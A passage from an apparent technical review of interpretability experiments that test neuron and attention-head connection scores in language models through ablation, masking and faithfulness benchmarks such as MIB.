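A high connection score implies that the later neuron would respond differently without the earlier neuron's output, and that the model's answer might change too. Researchers test such predictions by changing something inside the model and measuring the result. Most experiments remove whole neurons or attention heads, which cuts all their connections. Far fewer cut only the connections into a chosen neuron.

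### Removing the query neurons

For each sentence in their factual questions, Yu and Ananiadou ranked the feed-forward neurons by how strongly they activate the attention value neurons. They set the parameters of the top 1,000 shallow neurons to zero and ran the model again. That is about 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 large and 0.3% of those in Llama-7B. The table gives the fall in the correct token's probability:

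| | Language | Capital | Country | Colour | Number | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 96% | 99% | 94% | 97% | 96% | 88% |
| Llama-7B | 92% | 93% | 98% | 93% | 96% | 98% |

The average drop in probability is 95% in both models, while removing 1,000 random neurons lowered the probability by about 1%. The scores therefore identify neurons that the answer depends on. They might still misrepresent how those neurons work, because zeroing a neuron removes its output from every later computation. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 supplies 2% of the input to the value neurons and also helps determine where twenty heads attend. Removing it could destroy the answer by redirecting those heads, an effect that the contribution score doesn't include.

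The random neurons are also a weak control. Contribution scores tend to be higher for neurons with large activations and long value vectors. Most random neurons are probably close to inactive on any one text, so removing them would have little effect regardless of what they connect to. A better control would use 1,000 neurons from the same layers with similar activations and value vector lengths, but with value vectors nearly at right angles to the value neurons' keys. If removing those neurons did as much damage, the inner products would add nothing to the ranking.

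This is a real possibility in GPT-2 large, where feed-forward layer 0 ranks first as a source for every kind of answer and may work like a second token embedding. Removing its most active neurons could leave the model unable to identify the words of the prompt, which would spoil almost any prediction. Measuring predictions on unrelated questions would help check this. Yu and Ananiadou did so when they removed attention heads, but they report no such comparison for query neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats specificity (whether a removal harms only the predictions being studied) separately from necessity, and its tests include circuits made of neurons.

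A further step would show how much of the drop in the answer's probability comes from changes in the value neurons. After removing the query neurons, one could set the value neurons back to their original activations. If most of the answer's probability returned, the query neurons would have worked mainly by activating the value neurons. The experiment would still not separate direct connections from routes through other neurons.

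### Choosing neurons by their weights

In a removal experiment with closer controls, Wang tested connections from feed-forward neurons to induction heads, the attention heads that copy repeated text. Each test prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict them only in the second block, by copying the first. Wang measured the induction gain, which is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. For the intact GPT-2 small, it is 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40 nats.

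Wang ranked neurons by the sum of their squared coupling coefficients with the five strongest induction heads. This ranking uses only the weights, so it can't favour neurons just because they are active on the test prompts. Wang then replaced the top neurons' activations with their averages and did the same for five random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer:

| Model | Neurons removed | Gain lost, top-ranked | Gain lost, random sets (median) | Gain lost, random sets (highest) |
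|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 300 | 4.2% | 0.9% | 17.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 1,000 | 37.1% | 5.1% | 9.2% |

Removing the 1,000 top-ranked neurons from GPT-2 small raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.11 nats, compared with 0.05 for the random sets, so the damage was mostly specific to copying. This is good evidence that the coupling coefficient picks out relevant neurons. In Pythia-160m, the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.42 nats, so general damage could explain much of the lost gain from copying. Removing one random set of 300 neurons from that model did more harm than removing the 300 top-ranked ones.

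Induction is a hard test for neuron connections because it depends mostly on attention heads. Four of the five induction heads in GPT-2 small are among the three heads in their layer that align least with feed-forward neurons. Wang suggests that factual recall would be a fairer test but leaves it to future work.

### Cutting the inputs to one neuron

Knittel and Pfister left the earlier neurons running and changed only what a single target neuron received from them. They ranked the target's inputs by variance score and kept the actual contributions of the top-ranked ones, along with the token and position embeddings. For every other input, they substituted the contribution it would make at its average activation. If $K$ is the set of inputs they kept, the target's masked pre-activation is

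$$z_n' = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\Big(\sum_{s \in K} a_s\,(\tilde{k}_n \cdot v_s) + \sum_{s \notin K} \bar{a}_s\,(\tilde{k}_n \cdot v_s)\Big) + \tilde{b}_n.$$

The experiment covered every feed-forward neuron in four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The averages and variances came from one part of the MiniPile text collection, and the tests used another. For Qwen's gated neurons, the experiment covered only the gate input.

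One measure of success was the correlation between the masked and the original pre-activation across tokens. If the contributions are uncorrelated and those in $K$ account for a share $r$ of the pre-activation's variance, this correlation is $\sqrt{r}$. Keeping 81% of the variance would give a correlation of 0.9, and keeping a random quarter of equally important inputs would give 0.5.

The other measure was the AUROC, which shows how well the masked pre-activation separates tokens on which the neuron is active (activation above 0.5) from the rest. It is the chance that a random active token gets a higher value than a random inactive one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

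Both measures were high in all five models when Knittel and Pfister kept at least 10% of the inputs. With 5%, the AUROC was still above 0.9 in most layers. Qwen's middle layers did worse than its early and late ones. Keeping a random 25% of the inputs gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layer of each model. The choice of inputs therefore matters, and most of the information for choosing them comes from the weights rather than the variances.

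An AUROC of 0.9 still allows many mistakes when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 50 of 1,000 tokens. On average, 10% of the 950 inactive tokens rank above an active one. That is 95 tokens, more than the 50 active ones.

The high scores are also partly a result of the design. Since $\sigma(x)$ and all the activations keep their original values, one can compute $z_n'$ from saved activations without running the model again. The experiment measures how much of a sum remains when one keeps the terms that vary most, so the variance score has a built-in advantage. But the design doesn't guarantee that 5% of the terms would be enough. For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small, 5% is about 2,150 inputs, which is a small share of the network but far too many to inspect one by one, and the test doesn't check any of them separately.

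Fewer inputs may matter for any one token. Knittel and Pfister repeated the test after also replacing every upstream activation outside the top 5% of its layer with an average inactive value, and the AUROC barely changed. They consider their percentages upper bounds, because a method that chose different inputs for each text might need fewer.

### Masking every layer at once

Input errors that are too small to matter in one neuron may matter when thousands of neurons have them. Knittel and Pfister therefore applied every neuron's own mask in all feed-forward layers at once, so each layer received the errors of the layers before it. In Qwen, they masked the inputs to both the gate and the linear term. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss, on the held-out text.

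With relevance-based selection, perplexity hardly changed at moderate levels of masking. With random selection, removing only 25% of the connections made the model noticeably worse. As fewer connections were kept, perplexity rose faster, and relevance-based selection lost its advantage over keeping the neurons with the largest activation variances. This happened with between 10% and 5% of connections kept in GPT-2 small and medium, around 15% in GPT-2 large and XL, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen.

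The 5% that preserved most individual neurons was thus too little for the whole model. The larger GPT-2 models have 36 and 48 layers, which gives errors more chances to build up. Depth can't explain the difference between Qwen and GPT-2 medium, since both have 24 layers. Knittel and Pfister point to Qwen's gated neurons, where errors enter through two inputs that the model multiplies together.

This is the best evidence so far that high-scoring connections between neurons are useful, because the whole model had to rely on them. But the masks affect only the inputs to feed-forward neurons, which leaves two gaps that matter for factual answers. Attention heads can still read everything in the residual stream, and the masks do not remove the connections Yu and Ananiadou emphasise, those from query neurons to attention value neurons.

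Perplexity can also hide damage to rare knowledge. If one token in a thousand depends on a particular kind of fact, and the loss on those tokens rises by 5 nats, the average loss rises by 0.005 nats and perplexity by only 0.5%. This kind of damage is expected with a score based on variance, which is likely to miss rarely active neurons.

### Neurons that are active together

Aligned weights are useless if the two neurons are never active on the same text. Wang measured how strongly activations correlate on ordinary text for the 2,066 neuron pairs in GPT-2 small with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. The median absolute correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

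The connections are therefore not dormant, but a correlation of 0.31 doesn't show that one neuron drives the other, because both may respond to the same thing. For example, if an earlier neuron's value vector has a cosine of 0.8 with both its own key and a later neuron's key, and the remaining parts of the two keys are unrelated, the keys have a cosine of 0.64 with each other. The neurons would then tend to be active together even without the connection between them.

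Pairs with equally similar keys but no strong connection would be a fairer comparison than random pairs. Comparing signs would also help, because if the connection matters, the inner product and the correlation should usually have the same sign. Wang's comparison uses absolute values, so it doesn't test this.

### Removing a community of heads

Wang's main validation concerns attention heads, not neurons, and uses the community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small that contains all five induction heads. Replacing the outputs of these 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the induction gain. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

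The community includes the five known induction heads, so some of this effect was certain. Those five alone account for 60.8% of the gain. The other 25 members are a better test of the map. Removing only those 25 eliminated 72.9% of the gain, compared with 2.8% for the random sets used as their comparison. Analysing the weights therefore identified heads that matter for copying but that the usual behavioural test had missed.

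Wang repeated the experiment on five more models, with new random sets for GPT-2 small. The first control has the same number of heads in each layer as the community. The second has only the same total and excludes the community's members:

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Control by layer | Control by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
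| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The evidence is clearest in GPT-2 small and medium. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads does almost as much harm as removing the community, which Wang treats as a caveat. The control value in Pythia-2.8B is high for a different reason: the community fills so much of some layers that half of the heads in the layer-matched sets belong to it.

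Wang removed only the community with the induction heads, because its function was known in advance. Removing another community would show whether the boundaries matter, or whether removing any large group of well-connected heads would have the same effect. The experiment removes heads along with all their connections, so it is only indirect evidence for the links between them. Wang acknowledges that the map's neuron connections are still largely untested.

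### Enough inputs and necessary inputs

Masking experiments test whether the inputs that remain are sufficient, while removal experiments test whether what was removed is necessary, so a connection that passes one test may fail the other.

Suppose neurons A and B always have equal activations and each adds the same amount to a target's pre-activation. If B is fixed at its average while A varies, the target's pre-activation still has a correlation of 1 with its original values. The same is true if A is fixed instead, so either input is enough to predict the target and neither is necessary. In a gated neuron, however, one source may supply the gate input and another the linear term, in which case both are necessary.

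Knittel and Pfister state that their results show that sparse connections are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. A test for necessity would cut the 5% of inputs with the highest scores and keep the other 95%. If the target's activations persisted, the selected inputs would be one of several sufficient sets.

Researchers who study circuits often run both tests and call the results faithfulness and completeness. *Sparse Transformer* zeroes all neurons outside a circuit to measure how well the circuit reproduces the model's prediction, then zeroes the circuit's own neurons to see whether the prediction collapses. In 14 of 15 additional examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons scored at least 0.95 on faithfulness, and the median size was 12 neurons. Only a few of this model's neurons can be active at a time, which makes small circuits easier to find and zeroing less disruptive than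 in an ordinary transformer.

### What to put in place of an activation

Removing a neuron's influence requires replacing its activation with another value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the options. Zero is simple but arbitrary, and can put the model in a state that never occurs on real text. The neuron's average activation over a sample keeps whatever is constant across that sample. Its activation on another prompt keeps whatever the two prompts have in common.

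The choice of sample therefore helps to define what the experiment tests. Imagine a query neuron with an activation of 4 on every prompt about a basketball player, 2 on average over prompts about athletes, and 0.1 on average over general text:

| Replacement | Amount removed on "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" |
|---|---|
| Average over basketball players | 0 |
| Average over athletes | 2 |
| Average over general text | 3.9 |
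| Zero | 4 |

The neuron is irrelevant by the first row because it doesn't distinguish one basketball player from another, but important by the third because it distinguishes basketball from most other topics. Both results are correct because they are results for different questions.

Wang argues that zeroing components makes them look more important than they are, because later layers are adjusted to the components' average output. Yu and Ananiadou set the neurons' parameters to zero, so the 95% drop they found may be too high. Repeating the experiment with the neurons' average output over questions of the same kind, instead of zeros, would show how much of the drop depends on the particular sentence.

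### Compensation by other components

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is. In GPT-2 medium, the five strongest induction heads attend to exactly the tokens that the model should copy. Yet removing them reduces the induction gain by only 4.7%, as the loss on the repeated block rises from 0.20 to 0.62 nats. Removing the rest of their community as well reduces the gain by 93.4%.

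This can happen in two ways. The other heads may have been doing the same work all along, making the removed heads redundant. Or they may change their output after the first heads are removed, which researchers call self-repair. Neurons can show a similar effect. Suppose a value neuron adds 4 to the answer's logit. If the query neuron that activates it is removed, a previously inactive backup neuron adds 3. The logit then falls by only 1, although the query neuron was responsible for 4.

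Running the removal twice can separate the two. Later components respond freely in the first run, while in the second they all keep their original activations except the value neuron under study. In the example, the logit falls by 1 in the first run and by 4 in the second, and the difference of 3 measures self-repair. If the backup had been active from the start, both runs would give the same result. Yu and Ananiadou report only how much the answer's probability fell when everything could respond, so their figure already includes any such compensation.

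Removing components in groups reduces the problem but makes it harder to assign credit. In GPT-2 small, removing the five induction heads eliminates 60.8% of the gain, removing the head that feeds them eliminates 1.9%, and removing the other 24 community members eliminates 13.5%. These figures add up to 76.2%, but removing all 30 heads together eliminates 94.7%. The extra 18.5 points come from removing the groups together, so no list of scores for individual heads or connections can attribute them to particular components.

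### Faithfulness depends on the method

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices:

- the size of the components, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to change a whole component, a single edge or a complete path from input to output
- the replacement value
- the positions in the text
- whether to disrupt a normal run or restore a disrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

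Researchers compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices of method. In their own experiments, seemingly minor changes to the method often produced a very different faithfulness score for the same circuit.

The main case is a circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the model should answer "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit described it as a set of edges but tested it by replacing whole components. This kind of test leaves intact all the outgoing edges of any head in the circuit, including edges that are not part of the circuit, and those extra edges can raise the circuit's score. Testing individual edges is stricter, and it is the only one of the two methods that is relevant to connection scores.

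Restoring a disrupted run has a similar weakness. Researchers run the model on a sentence with different names, then put back the outputs that the circuit's heads produced on the original sentence. Those outputs can reach later components along any edge. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the circuit.

The choice of metric also affects what a test can show. A 95% drop in the answer's probability could mean that its logit fell by about 3 or that its competitors' logits rose by about 3. The difference between the logits of "basketball" and "soccer" would show whether the model still associates Tim Duncan with basketball rather than soccer, even if it has begun to favour some unrelated word.

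### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes the tasks, the replacement values and the measures to make such comparisons fairer. The benchmark uses two familiar tasks, the sentences about John and Mary and simple arithmetic, along with two kinds of multiple-choice question. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt has a counterfactual version, and components outside the circuit take the values they have on that version.

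If $m$ is the logit difference between the answers to the two versions, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and −4 with everything replaced. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 then has a faithfulness of 0.75, and one with a difference of 6 has a faithfulness of 1.25.

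Whether 1.25 is better than 0.75 depends on the aim. A circuit can outperform the full model if it leaves out components that work against the answer, as the edge-deletion method of Yao and colleagues tends to do. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, both averaged over circuit sizes. If $C_k$ is a method's circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges, they are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

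CPR rewards circuits that perform well. CMD penalises any departure from the full model, so if the full model scores 1, it treats scores of 0.75 and 1.25 as equally bad. In practice, the researchers test ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of that range, so a method can do well on either measure even if it does badly on the small circuits people hope to understand.

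Methods that use gradients or train a mask over the edges did best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped in a competition based on the benchmark. A high average score may therefore not justify keeping a connection whose effect varies greatly between examples.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to use a known circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method scores the circuit's edges higher than the others. This avoids the arguments about ablation, but the model is artificial. A more basic limitation for neuron connections is that the benchmark's nodes are typically attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so a method could do well on it and still rank the connections between neurons badly.

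### A test for a single connection

To test one connection, an experiment has to change what one neuron receives from another and leave both neurons' other connections alone. Take an earlier neuron $s$ and a value neuron $t$, both active at "of" in "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", in a model without gated neurons. Let $a_s'$ be the activation of $s$ at the same point in a prompt about a soccer player. The experiment changes the pre-activation of $t$ to

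$$z_t' = z_t - \frac{(a_s - a_s')(\tilde{k}_t \cdot v_s)}{\sigma(x)}.$$

Every other component still receives the original output of $s$. Keeping $\sigma(x)$ fixed is appropriate here because the stream itself doesn't change, but it would be less appropriate when cutting thousands of inputs.

The experiment runs the rest of the model from the new activation of $t$ and measures the logit difference between "basketball" and "soccer". The change in $z_t$ follows from the formula, so measuring it would test nothing. A second run replaces $s$ for all later components that read it. If the logit difference is 4.0 in the intact model, 3.4 with only the connection changed, and 1.0 with $s$ replaced everywhere, the connection has an effect of 0.6, or 20% of the neuron's total effect of 3.0. Experiments that remove whole query neurons measure only the total effect.

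Comparing the 0.6 with other connections would show whether the score had predicted anything:

| Comparison | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Same $s$, another target in the same layer with a similar activation but a low score | $s$ affects all active neurons about equally |
| Same $t$, another source with a similar activation and value vector length but a low score | Any active source affects $t$ as much |
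| Same connection on prompts where $s$ has its usual activation but the answer is not a sport | The connection affects every prediction |

A single connection will usually have a much smaller effect than 0.6, because a value neuron has so many inputs. Small effects are easier to measure here than in biology, since a model gives essentially the same output each time it runs on the same text. The variation comes from differences between prompts and between pairs of neurons, so the experiment needs many of both. One could take several hundred pairs across the range of scores and check whether higher scores go with larger effects on new prompts. One could also compare the three scores directly by ranking the same pairs by contribution, cosine and variance.

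Repeating the runs with all later components except $t$ held at their original activations would reveal self-repair, in which later components compensate for the intervention. Running the prompt about the soccer player with only this connection set to its value for Tim Duncan would show how far the connection alone can move the answer.

If $t$ is a gated neuron, $s$ affects it through both the gate input and the linear term. The experiment needs three runs, one changing each input and one changing both, because the two changes multiply. If $t$ is an attention neuron and $s$ is active at "can", the change applies only to what $t$ receives from that position, with the attention weights held fixed. A separate experiment would change what $s$ contributes to the head's queries and keys, to measure the influence on attention that contribution scores leave out.
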